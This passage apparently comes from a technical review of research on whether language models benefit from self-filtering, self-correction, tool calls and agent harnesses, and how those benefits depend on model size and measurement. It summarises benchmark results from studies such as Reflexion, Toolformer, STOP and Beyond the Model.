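| 1.8 billion | 32.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 billion | 50.2 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 14 billion | 63.9 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 32 billion | 70.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
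| 72 billion | 74.6 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

Song and colleagues describe the relative gap as rising steadily with training compute, and conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at a different slope for each model family. The gap does rise overall, but it dips between 4 and 7 billion parameters, and most families have only two to four models. The trend also disappeared in two of the three instruction-tuned families they tried.

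The absolute gap in this family, by contrast, rises from zero to about two points by 4 billion parameters and then stays roughly level. Much of the rise in the relative gap therefore comes from the shrinking number of errors left to remove. The relative gap is still informative, because a strong model's errors are probably harder to spot, and a weaker judge would catch fewer of them. But the absolute gap is the better guide to how many points self-filtering will add.

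The evidence for a lower threshold is also weaker than the paper's text suggests. Song and colleagues report that the gap is zero or negative under nearly all methods for three small models: Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. The GSM8K scores support this only for Qwen-1.5, which lost accuracy under six of the eight filters. The other two models gained accuracy under seven of the eight, though by less than one point whenever they reasoned before judging.

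How a model judged answers could matter more than its size. When the models gave a label without reasoning and the filter kept the top fifth of answers to each question, Qwen-1.5 gained 7.4 points at 7 billion parameters but lost 5.6 at 14 billion. Judging after reasoning gave smaller but more dependable gains, and it helped every medium-sized and large model.

To see why the absolute gap stays level, Song and colleagues had models from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families judge each other's answers. The gap grew with the size of the judge when the answers were held fixed. It shrank with the size of the model writing the answers when the judge was held fixed, because the mistakes became harder to detect. When a model judges its own answers, both effects apply and partly cancel.

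### What models can and cannot check

Self-filtering barely improved accuracy on factual questions. On 3,610 trivia questions from Natural Questions, no model that Song and colleagues tested gained as much as one point, although the best ones answered more than 40% correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact has little to check its answer against. Luo and colleagues found a similar division in PaLM 2. Larger versions were better at judging their own solutions to GSM8K problems, but on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, every size did about as well as guessing. A model can redo a calculation and notice a slip, but if its answer came from a false belief, it will judge the answer correct because of that same belief.

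Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, nevertheless found a large gap between models' ability to check facts and their ability to produce them. They fine-tuned eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce the answer themselves. With more training, the gap usually closed because the models learned to do both.

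The two results are compatible, because Davidson and colleagues gave the models answers to judge, half of which were correct. Song and colleagues had the models judge only their own answers, and a filter can't select a correct answer that the model never produces. The ability to recognise a fact is therefore much less useful when the model has to generate the candidate answers than when a user or a search tool supplies them.

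Sudoku shows that a task can be easy to check in principle but still too hard for most models. Song and colleagues used 288 four-by-four puzzles, where checking a solution only means looking for repeated numbers. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, and Llama-3.1 70B's from 1.7% to 7.2%. Almost none of the smaller models improved usefully, and neither did Llama-2 70B or Llama-3 70B, so size alone was not enough. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' training text included examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking sudoku.

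Models can also train on the answers that pass their own filter and then repeat the process. For Qwen-1.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap on GSM8K fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and this did not take noticeably longer for larger models. The answers also became less varied, probably because the models settled on some wrong answers that they consistently approved. In the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved more than the filter could account for, because training also taught them to put answers in the required format.

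### Early results on revision

Two years before *Mind the Gap*, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned five models of different sizes to summarise one aspect of a text, criticise a summary, and rewrite it in response to a criticism. In one example, the task was to describe the setting of a story about a king who never gives orders and does all the work himself. The first summary put the story in a medieval kingdom, the criticism was that the setting is a video game, and the rewritten summary put the kingdom in Minecraft.

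Human raters found that larger models criticised their own summaries more helpfully, even though those summaries had fewer flaws. Revision also improved the larger models' summaries but did little or nothing for the smaller models'. In that comparison, a model could keep its original summary if it rated the revision lower, which limited how many good summaries it could spoil. When Saunders and colleagues removed this option, the small models did exceptionally badly.

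They saw "no strong reason" to believe that the tendency of larger models to write better critiques was a fundamental pattern, and the results were less clear on synthetic tasks such as addition and alphabetizing words. The five models were also pretrained on different data, so size was not the only difference between them. Critique was not clearly the best use of the extra computation either. Writing eight new summaries and picking the best was competitive with revising in response to a selected critique, and rewriting the summary eight times without any critique may have been better than both.

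Two studies at Anthropic reported thresholds for related abilities. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported the 52-billion-parameter figure for P(True), in which a model rates its own answers. Deep Ganguli and colleagues (2023) used the term "moral self-correction" for the ability to give less biased answers when told to, which they found in models with about 22 billion parameters or more. The instruction came with the question, so the study tested whether models could follow a request, not whether they could find a mistake in an earlier answer.

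*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for tasks that a model can attempt more than once. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. In a simulated household, one task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The model picked up the mug, went to look for the lamp and failed the task. The model wrote in its note that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should have found the lamp first, and it succeeded on its second attempt. For programming tasks, the model writes up to six tests for its code, runs them, and writes a note if any fail.

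On HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%. StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model, scored 26% with or without it, averaged over eight runs. Shinn and colleagues concluded that self-correction emerges in stronger, larger models. The null result for StarChat-beta is solid, but the two models differ in training as well as size, so comparing them can't establish where a threshold lies or whether size is responsible for it.

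Three OpenAI models gained 12 to 25 points from Reflexion on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The gains didn't grow with the strength of the model. GPT-4 gained 12 points in both versions of the experiment, while the older text-davinci-003 gained 17 and 25. In these experiments, a program also compared each answer with the answer key and told the model whether the answer was right. The model retried only the questions it got wrong, so it couldn't spoil a right answer. With f at zero, the net gain is (1 − a)r, so when GPT-4 went from 68% to 80%, it repaired about 38% of its wrong answers. This is evidence that GPT-4 could use feedback, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

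### The dispute over unaided self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then correct it, without any information about whether the answer was right. The models could not reliably correct their reasoning and often did worse after trying, according to a summary in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* by Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025).

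Shinn and colleagues had found the same thing in one of their own experiments. They gave GPT-4 the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust. It solved 60% at the first attempt and 68% with the full method. When it had to reflect without running any tests, it solved 52%, or 26 problems instead of 30, so it must have spoiled at least four correct answers. Shinn and colleagues explain that without tests GPT-4 couldn't tell when a program was already correct, so it kept editing. Running the tests without writing a diagnosis left the score at 60%, so on these problems GPT-4 needed both the test results and the written diagnosis to improve.

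Even tests help only if they are reliable. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score from 80% to 77%. Of the programs that passed GPT-4's own tests, 16% were wrong, and Reflexion accepted them without a second attempt. On HumanEval, the figure was 1%. Of the MBPP programs that failed the tests, 59% were correct, so the model often tried to repair programs that already worked.

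Luo and colleagues tested judgement separately from revision. They collected about 3,000 answers to problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and asked models from several families whether each was right. On the mathematics and general-knowledge problems, small and medium-sized models did about as well as guessing, and among the base models only the largest PaLM 2 did clearly better. On the programming problems, even that model judged only 54% of answers correctly. A model that flags right and wrong answers equally often has no useful judgement to guide its revisions. The test was harder than everyday use because Luo and colleagues chose convincing wrong answers and, where they could, questions on which models were nearly evenly split.

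Models' unaided judgements of their own answers could still help with selection. Luo and colleagues had models make 64 attempts at each GSM8K problem and, where the vote among them was close, discard the answers they judged wrong before the final vote. Accuracy rose slightly, from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM 2, from 83.5% to 84.0% for ChatGPT and from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4 (about five problems). Huang and colleagues were right that the large models of 2023 were poor at revising their reasoning unaided, but judgements too unreliable to justify rewriting a single answer were still good enough to help filter a set of attempts.

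### What reinforcement learning changed

Developers now train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its final answer is correct. A model loses the reward if it spoils a right answer along the way and gets it if it repairs a wrong one, so this training affects both rates in the break-even formula. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied it directly to a base model to make R1-Zero, which, according to Silver and colleagues, checks its own work as it writes. DeepSeek also passed this behaviour on to models as small as 1.5 billion parameters through distillation, which means training them on the larger model's outputs.

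Silver and colleagues compared reasoning and non-reasoning models by inserting errors into their solutions. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, a different model (Llama 3.1 405B) added a mistake, and the first model continued from the altered text as if it were its own. In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for overtime. The altered text used 1.5 instead, giving an overtime rate of $15. Llama 3.3 70B then wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and recalculated the rate as $12.

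The table gives scores on GSM8K with and without a planted error. QwQ and R1 are the two reasoning models.

| Model | Parameters | No planted error (%) | Planted error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7 billion | 88.0 | 10.8 |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 billion | 87.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 90.8 | 12.1 |
| QwQ Preview | 32 billion | 95.2 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 96.4 | 43.1 |
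| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 95.1 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 96.4 | 89.3 |

Among the five models without reasoning training, the two largest recovered about four times as often as the rest, even though all five solved the original problems about equally well. Reasoning training seems to matter at least as much as size, since QwQ recovered more often than Qwen2.5, which has more than twice as many parameters. But QwQ lost this advantage when the opening of the solution came from a different model. Its score fell to 24.0%, below those of Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, while R1 still scored 87.0%.

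The experiment did not compare different sizes within one model family, so it can't locate a size threshold. Every solution contained a mistake, so the experiment measured only repair and did not penalize a model for doubting everything it read. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the planted mistakes may also have been easier to notice than a model's own.

Some ability to self-correct appears during pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tracked this ability in OLMo-2, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave 40 snapshots from different points in training a chain of thought containing a mistake, added "Wait," and let the model continue. On one puzzle, a 7-billion-parameter snapshot trained on only 198 billion tokens (roughly 8 × 10²¹ FLOP) wrote that the count had left out the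 cow.

Accuracy after a planted mistake rose with the logarithm of training compute on all six sets of tasks, with an average correlation of 0.76 (1 would be a perfect straight line). The models showed no sign of needing a minimum amount of training before they could correct anything. Part of this rise must reflect general improvement, because the researchers counted every correct final answer as reflection, even if the model never mentioned a mistake. But models with more training also explicitly mentioned mistakes more often.

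As compute increased, the models improved much less regularly at correcting their own mistakes than at pointing them out. The correlation between correction accuracy and compute ranged from 0.09 on trivia to 0.69 on a task about the inputs of computer programs. The correction test was harder by design, since it used only questions that every snapshot of a given size had got wrong.

The researchers also replaced "Wait," with "Wait, I made a mistake", and accuracy on the altered GSM8K problems rose considerably. Many models could evidently fix an error once told about it, so detecting the error was a large part of the difficulty. The prompt is only practical if the user already knows which answers are wrong, because it would also push the model to change correct ones.

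### Reviewing an agent's steps

A model working as an agent takes a series of actions with tools, and it can review each action before carrying it out. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. One copy of the model proposed each step, and another copy of the same model approved it or wrote a replacement, so no gain could have come from a stronger supervisor.

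In one version the reviewer had no task-specific instructions, and in the other it had written guidance. The researchers adapted this guidance from a specialised harness, which they had improved by studying failures on training tasks. The spreadsheet guidance, for instance, included a warning that agents often overwrite cells the user has already filled in as examples. If the agent tried to finish without checking for this, the reviewer would replace that step with a command to compare the new file with the original. The tasks involved editing spreadsheets, using simulated apps from a set called AppWorld, and working out which ingredients would produce a given chemical.

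| Task | Model | No review (%) | Review alone (%) | Review with guidance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.0 | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| AppWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.0 | 76.8 | 89.3 |
| AppWorld | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4 | 94.6 | 96.4 |
| Chemistry | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 |
| Chemistry | GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.0 | 53.0 | 67.0 |

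Review alone raised the average from 68.6% to 69.2%. Each score comes from a single run on 100 tasks or 56 groups of tasks, and no score changed by more than three tasks, so chance could easily explain the changes. Review with guidance raised the average to 81.1%. Most of that gain must come from the content of the guidance, since the specialised harness reached 78.1% without any reviewer. So even in 2026, two strong models gained little from rereading their own proposed steps, but a good deal from checking them against a list of known mistakes.

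The guidance also seems to require a capable model. Ye and colleagues report that with weaker models, review can make results worse and loses its advantage over building the same guidance into the harness as code.

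## Tool use and agent software

A model that rereads its own answer can rely only on its own judgement. A tool can supply what the model lacks, such as an exact sum, today's date or an encyclopedia entry. But the model still has to call the tool correctly, and most tools did not help the smallest models that researchers tested.

### One tool call

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) taught language models to insert tool calls into the text they were writing. In one example, a model was writing that 400 out of 1,400 participants had passed a test. Before giving the percentage, it wrote a calculator call with the expression 400 / 1400, followed by an arrow. At the arrow, the surrounding program paused the model, ran the calculation, inserted the result (0.29) and resumed the model, which then wrote "29%".

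For tool use to work, the model has to call a tool when it would help, write the call in a form the program can read, get a useful result, and use that result correctly.

Some arithmetic shows when calling pays. Suppose that a model working alone answers a question correctly with probability d. If it calls a tool instead, the call is well formed with probability c, and a well-formed call leads to the right final answer with probability t. If a malformed call always loses the question, calling pays when

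ct > d

With t = 0.95 and d = 0.2, c only has to exceed 0.21, so a model can gain from the tool even if it gets most of its calls wrong. With d = 0.9, c has to exceed 0.947, so a model that already does well without the tool has to get almost every call right.

The condition depends heavily on how the software around a model handles malformed calls, so that software can create a threshold or remove it. If the program lets the model answer without the tool after a malformed call, accuracy is ct + (1 − c)d, which is above d whenever t is above d, however small c is. In the first example, the accuracy of a model with c = 0.1 falls from 20% to 9.5% if malformed calls count as wrong answers, but rises to 27.5% if the model can fall back on its own answer.

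How often the model calls the tool matters less for whether the tool helps or hurts. If the model calls it on a random fraction n of questions, the benefit is n(ct − d), so calling it rarely makes a gain smaller but doesn't turn it into a loss.

### Toolformer's size threshold

Schick and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters. They showed it a few examples of tool calls and had it add possible calls to ordinary web text. A program ran every call and kept only those whose results made the next words easier for the model to predict. It kept a question about the length of the Nile, because the next words gave the length, but discarded the question "Who was last time I was with?" They then fine-tuned the model on the text with the remaining calls.

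The table compares the trained model with its calls switched off and on. GPT-3, which had no tools, is about 25 times larger.

| Test | Calls off (%) | Calls on (%) | GPT-3 175B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv (maths) | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| MAWPS (maths) | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| T-REx (facts) | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
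| Dateset (dates) | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

The model used the calculator on 97.9% of the maths problems but got more than half of them wrong. A calculator doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, so the model must often have entered the wrong calculation. It could also use the calculator only once per problem, which isn't enough for many problems with several steps.

To see how the benefit depends on size, Schick and colleagues repeated the training on four GPT-2 models with 124 million, 355 million, 775 million and 1.6 billion parameters, using three of the tools. The two smallest scored about the same with tool calls on or off. Tool calls began to help at about 775 million parameters, and the gap between on and off was still large at 6.7 billion. The exception was Wikipedia search, which also helped smaller models. Schick and colleagues suggest that it was easier to use. A search needs only a few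 keywords, whereas a calculator needs the right expression.

This threshold is about a hundredth of the size at which chain-of-thought prompting began to help on maths problems, probably in part because these models learned to call tools through fine-tuning, not from examples in a prompt. The scratchpad, which has the lowest threshold in the 2022 list, also relied on fine-tuning.

Schick and colleagues raised GPT-J's score on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, by making it easier for the model to start a tool call. Normally, a model starts a call only if the marker that opens one is its most likely next token. Under that rule, GPT-J made calls on 8.5% of the questions and scored 19.3%, barely above the 18.9% it scored without tools. When the program instead started a call whenever the marker was among the ten most likely tokens, the model called a tool on every question and scored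 26.3%.

The model tended to skip the tool on T-REx questions it could already answer, though. Under the normal rule, it got 44.3% right on the questions where it made no call, compared with 34.9% on all the questions when it had no tools.

### Writing a valid call

A larger model can be worse at writing calls. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ToolEyes*, tested ten models on 382 requests with a library of 568 tools, and required every call to follow a fixed layout. Meta's Llama 2 chat models scored 13.6% at 7 billion parameters, 18.0% at 13 billion and only 5.3% at 70 billion. The largest model tended to add friendly sentences after its call, which the program couldn't parse, and its interactions failed completely in 91% of the tests. In the notation above, c had collapsed. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on tool use scored 56.3%, so the problem was one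 of habit and not of size. (GPT-4 marked parts of the test, so the exact scores depend on its judgement.)

Santillana (2026), in *VectraYX-Nano*, got far smaller models to write tool calls. The models had 42 million and 260 million parameters and answered computer security questions in Spanish. Each of the 200 test questions required one of five tools, and at first neither model ever named the right one. The 42-million-parameter model gave a 65% probability to starting its reply with the Spanish word "En" and less than 0.1% to the marker that opens a tool call.

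Santillana then gave the models a short extra round of fine-tuning on tool calls. With 296 examples, the score stayed at zero. With 2,801 examples, it rose to 14.5% for the smaller model and 44.5% for the larger, averaged over four runs each. Santillana describes this as a density threshold, somewhere between one tool example per 211 ordinary fine-tuning examples and one per 21. Mixing the same 2,801 examples into the main fine-tuning gave the smaller model a score of 23.0%.

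A model that picked one of the five tools at random would score 20%, so the 42-million-parameter model seems to have learned to write a call without learning which tool to choose. The density explanation is also incomplete, because Santillana counted about a tenth of the original fine-tuning set as tool examples, and the model trained on that set scored zero. The kind of example probably matters as well as the number.

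Larger models still scored higher. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 scored 60.0% at 3 billion parameters and 88.0% at 7 billion, though each figure comes from one run. But more pretraining hurt the 42-million-parameter model. When Santillana trained it on up to twice as much text, most versions dropped back to zero and the best reached 16%. All these scores measure only whether the model named the right tool, because Santillana never ran the tools.

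### Trying a tool at all

A model that can write a perfect tool call may still not try one. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *LOMEKWI*, gave models long-division problems and between 4 and 20 tools with meaningless one-letter names. One tool would give the answer and the others would return "no result". In practice every tool returned "no result". The researchers then treated each tool in turn as the working one and calculated how often the model would have found it.

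They used two prompts. In the plain one, they told the model only that the tools existed and that it could call them. In the other, they added that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem. The table shows how often models in the Qwen3.5 family found that tool.

| Parameters | Plain prompt (%) | Told that one tool works (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 29 | 42 |
| 4 billion | 10 | 28 |
| 9 billion | 5 | 24 |
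| 27 billion | 2 | 60 |

With the plain prompt, larger models found the tool less often, and the rate did not recover among the largest models. This did little harm to Qwen3.5, because the 27-billion-parameter model solved 157 of 180 problems by hand. Its d was high, and trying up to 20 unknown tools would have helped it little. The family's overall success rate rose with size from 46% to 88%.

In the older Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model failed to try tools that it could use. It solved none of the problems by hand, yet it found the working tool only 6% of the time. When told that one tool would work, it found that tool 85% of the time.

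The U-shape in the right-hand column appeared only with the stronger hint. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues think the smallest models try tools because they have no alternative, the middle ones overrate their own arithmetic, and the largest try tools as a precaution. The 9-billion-parameter model fits this account, since it called no tool in 80 of 180 attempts even with the hint. However, the evidence for overconfidence comes from transcripts and counts of tool calls, and the researchers did not manipulate confidence directly.

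They found a similar decline in a game about opening locked doors, where combining the right two objects makes a machine that produces keys. Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, although more capable models generally won more often.

### Tools that suit the model

A small model may gain from tools it could not have designed. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model both to write tools and to use them. Each tool was a short Python function with a description of its inputs, and the model earned a reward when the tool led to correct answers.

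Tam and colleagues gave these tools to LFM2.5, a 350-million-parameter model about half the size at which models began to benefit from Toolformer. On ten kinds of puzzle left out of training, its accuracy rose from 11.6% to 42.9%. Tools that the same 4-billion-parameter model made before this training raised it only to 23.4%. Using the help took much less skill than producing it, as with the small Llama model that did better with GPT-4o's instructions than with its own. A 30-billion-parameter model also did slightly better with the trained model's tools (74.5%) than with its own (71.9%).

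### Harnesses that a model improves itself

An agent may make dozens of tool calls in a task, and errors compound as they do in a chain of thought. If each call has a 95% chance of being well formed, the chance that 20 in a row are all well formed is 36%. Harnesses raise these odds by returning error messages, offering better tools or adding checks. A harness is an ordinary program, so a model that can write code can also try to improve it.

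Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, tested whether a model could improve the program that calls it. They began with a short program, the "improver", that asks a model for several improved versions of a piece of code, scores them and returns the best. They then ran the improver on its own source code. They scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to a test problem, in which a program has to learn a hidden rule about strings of ten bits from examples that are sometimes mislabelled. The model's parameters stayed the same throughout.

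Across five runs with GPT-4, the average score rose over the first few rounds. One improved program kept the three best solutions so far and alternated between refining them and trying something bolder. Another, developed over four rounds on the bit-string problem, also worked on problems not used in its development. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, it scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original program.

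With GPT-3.5, only three of 25 runs (12%) gained 3% or more, and the average score fell. Many of its ideas were sensible, but its code was often wrong or too simple. One idea was to replace random strings in the code, which did little damage to a short solution but broke the longer improver. Some runs produced an improver that returned its input unchanged, so no further progress was possible. Performance also declined with Mixtral, an open model, but more slowly, partly because many of its edits were harmless changes such as better documentation.

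With the original program, GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 (65% to 61%), mainly because some of GPT-4's more elaborate solutions ran out of time. So GPT-3.5 did well enough in a harness that people had written, and fell behind only when it had to write one itself. A mistake in an improver also does more harm than a mistake in a single answer, because it affects every later round. It is unclear at what model size this ability begins, because the three models differ in too many ways.

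### Ten models in two harnesses

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of harnesses and capability so far. Hu and colleagues ran ten models in two harnesses on three sets of software tasks. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line. The other, OpenCode, is a full product that adds components for working with files, using tools and managing long histories. Five of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen series (Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.7-Max) and five were from DeepSeek (R1 to V4-Pro). Hu and colleagues ranked the models within each series by their scores on an independent coding index.

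The tasks differed in how open-ended they were. In SWE-bench Pro, the model has to repair faults that users have reported in existing software, usually by changing a few functions. In ProgramBench, it has to rebuild an entire program from scratch. It can run the original to see how it behaves, and may have to write tens of thousands of lines of code. In GitTaskBench, the model is given a real-world goal and a code repository, and has to work out how to use the repository to reach the goal.

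The table summarises how much better the models did in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

| Tasks | Number | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs (SWE-bench Pro) | 300 | Gain shrinks from 6.0 to 2.7 points as models improve | Little gain for R1, more for the middle models, 0.6 points for V4-Pro |
| Whole programs (ProgramBench) | 70 | Consistent gain only for the newest models | Consistent gain only for the newest models |
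| Open goals (GitTaskBench) | 54 | Gain begins at Qwen3.6-Max, the fourth of five | Gain begins at V3.1, the third of five |

On repairs, a richer harness helped the weaker Qwen models most, while the gain within the DeepSeek series rose and then fell. On the more open-ended work, the richer harness helped mainly the stronger models of both series.

The models' behaviour helps explain the DeepSeek pattern. On repairs, R1 stopped after about 9 steps in OpenCode, half as many as in the simpler harness, so it hardly used the extra features. V3.2 took 89 steps and made 101 tool calls. V4-Pro took only 32 steps but made 70 calls, often several at once. It used OpenCode efficiently, but it solved nearly as many problems without OpenCode (33.7%) as with it (34.3%).

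Scores from a public leaderboard also show smaller gains on software repairs with a stronger model. On SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software faults, the more elaborate harness OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by 5.5 points with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet.

These patterns are based on small numbers of problems. On the 300 repair problems, Qwen's gain fell from 6.0 points to 2.7, or from 18 extra problems to 8, which could be partly chance. V4-Pro's gain is two problems. The open-ended sets are smaller still, and each GitTaskBench task is worth almost two points.

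Hu and colleagues give two reasons why the gains shrink on repairs. Repairs follow a fairly fixed routine, so a strong model needs little guidance. Developers have also focused heavily on this type of task and may have trained newer models on it. If so, part of what looks like a general effect of capability comes from training on one kind of problem.

### Which parts of a harness helped

The gain for strong models on ProgramBench is better supported, because Hu and colleagues repeated that comparison on all 200 tasks. OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9% to 51.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1% to 52.5%. Both models scored slightly higher with Anthropic's Claude Code, another full product.

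They then added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Dedicated tools for reading, writing and finding files added 4.6 points for Qwen and 3.5 for DeepSeek. Specialized assistants, which were separate runs of the same model with their own instructions for jobs such as comparing the new program's output with the original's, added 5.9 and 4.5 points. General-purpose assistants for stages such as design and testing lowered both models' scores.

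Compressing the task history more than halved the text that the models had to read, but it too lowered the scores, by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it removed details that the models needed later. With all the components on, including the harmful ones, Qwen gained 7.4 points and DeepSeek 6.2, most of the gain that OpenCode had given them.

In the simple harness, Qwen ran the original program too often when rebuilding jq, a program for processing data, and too rarely when rebuilding calcurse, a calendar program. On jq, it ran the original 133 times and passed 25% of the tests, compared with 43 times and 68% with all the components. On calcurse, it ran the original only three times before writing its own version and passed 62% of the tests. With the components, it ran the original 45 times and passed 75%.

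This part of the study used only the strongest model from each series, so it shows which components help a capable model but not whether they would help or hurt a weak one.

### A prediction that failed

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested the idea that stronger models depend less on their harness, and published this prediction before collecting any data. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, and gave each model three attempts at every question.

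There were three harnesses. In ReAct, the simplest, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, the same model acts as planner, actor and rater. In the third, the model writes a full plan and then carries it out. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst harness, excluding attempts that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models.

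| Model | Level 1 (points) | Level 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Within the Claude family, the gap on the easier questions shrank as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku, the weakest model, to 3 for Opus, the strongest. On the harder questions, contrary to the prediction, Opus had the largest gap of all, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

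That arrangement also gave bigger gains to stronger Claude models on the harder questions. Compared with ReAct, it added 19 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. But it added only about 6 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5, which are also strong models, so capability alone doesn't explain which models benefit. Starace concludes that a model's family mattered more than its capability.

The 28-point figure is probably too high. If the failed attempts count as wrong answers, Opus's gap on the harder questions is only 14 points. Leaving them out is fairer to the harness, but the fault affected attempts to fetch web pages, and those questions may have been harder than average. ReAct also had a web browser instead of the search tool, and it had no text editor, so part of its deficit may be due to the tools. Chance also inflates each gap somewhat, because the best of three noisy scores will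 usually exceed the worst even if the harnesses are equally good.

Starace also switched off reasoning for every model to limit costs. Models that reason at length before acting might do some of the planning themselves and gain less from a harness that makes them plan.

### Substituting for skill and multiplying it

Hu and colleagues suggest that a harness makes up for missing skill on routine tasks and amplifies existing skill on open-ended ones. A simple calculation shows how both could happen. Suppose a model in a basic harness completes a fraction m of its tasks.

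On a routine task, a better harness might supply exactly what a weak model lacks, such as a reliable way to edit a file. If this rescues a fixed fraction h of the failures, whichever model is at work, the benefit is

h(1 − m)

With h = 0.2, a model that completes 10% of tasks gains 18 points, and one that completes 90% gains only 2.

On an open-ended task, the harness might supply only an opportunity, such as a way to compare a new program with the original. The model still has to decide what to compare and fix what it finds. If the fraction of failures it rescues is proportional to its own skill, the benefit is

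hm(1 − m)

With h = 0.4, the gain is 3.6 points at m = 0.1, 10 points at m = 0.5, and 3.6 points at m = 0.9. Harnesses would therefore appear to help stronger models more in a study that tested only weak and mid-level models, and less in a study that tested only mid-level and strong ones. The rise and fall in the DeepSeek series on repairs could be a single curve of this kind.

The two formulas fit several of the results. The strongest models completed less than half of ProgramBench in the basic harness, which puts them on the rising part of the curve. Opus's gap was small on GAIA's easier questions, where it had little left to gain, and large on the harder ones. GPT-3.5's failure to improve its own improver also fits. *Harness-Zero* found that a reviewer can make weaker models worse, which fits too, although neither formula allows for harm.

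Other results don't fit the formulas well. The second formula predicts that the benefit peaks when a model completes half its tasks, but on repairs the benefit had almost disappeared for V4-Pro, which solved only about a third of them. The rest may have been too hard for V4-Pro with any harness, or it may have already learned in training the routine that OpenCode was meant to supply. Neither formula explains why Gemini and GPT-5.5 gained much less than Opus from a planner, actor and rater.

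The idea is therefore plausible but not well tested. Hu and colleagues proposed it after seeing their results, and they compared only two harnesses, which differ in many ways. Starace made predictions before having the data, but the one about capability was that stronger models would be less sensitive, with no exception for harder tasks.

None of these studies isolates the effect of size, either. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in each series come from successive releases, with different training data and more training in tool use. DeepSeek's R1, V3, V3.1 and V3.2 all have about 671 billion parameters, so size cannot explain why OpenCode helped R1 only a little and its successors much more.

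## How measurement can create, hide or move a threshold

Whether a technique seems to help only large models depends partly on how researchers mark the test answers, how many questions they ask and which models they compare. Any of these choices can create an apparent threshold or shift a real one.

### All-or-nothing marking

The best-known criticism of emergence concerns marking. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many reported jumps come from scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly right answer. Suppose that a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, following a power law (N/c)^α with α below zero. Its chance of getting a single token right is then

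p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which rises smoothly too. If an answer is L tokens long and each token succeeds or fails independently, the whole answer is right with probability p^L.

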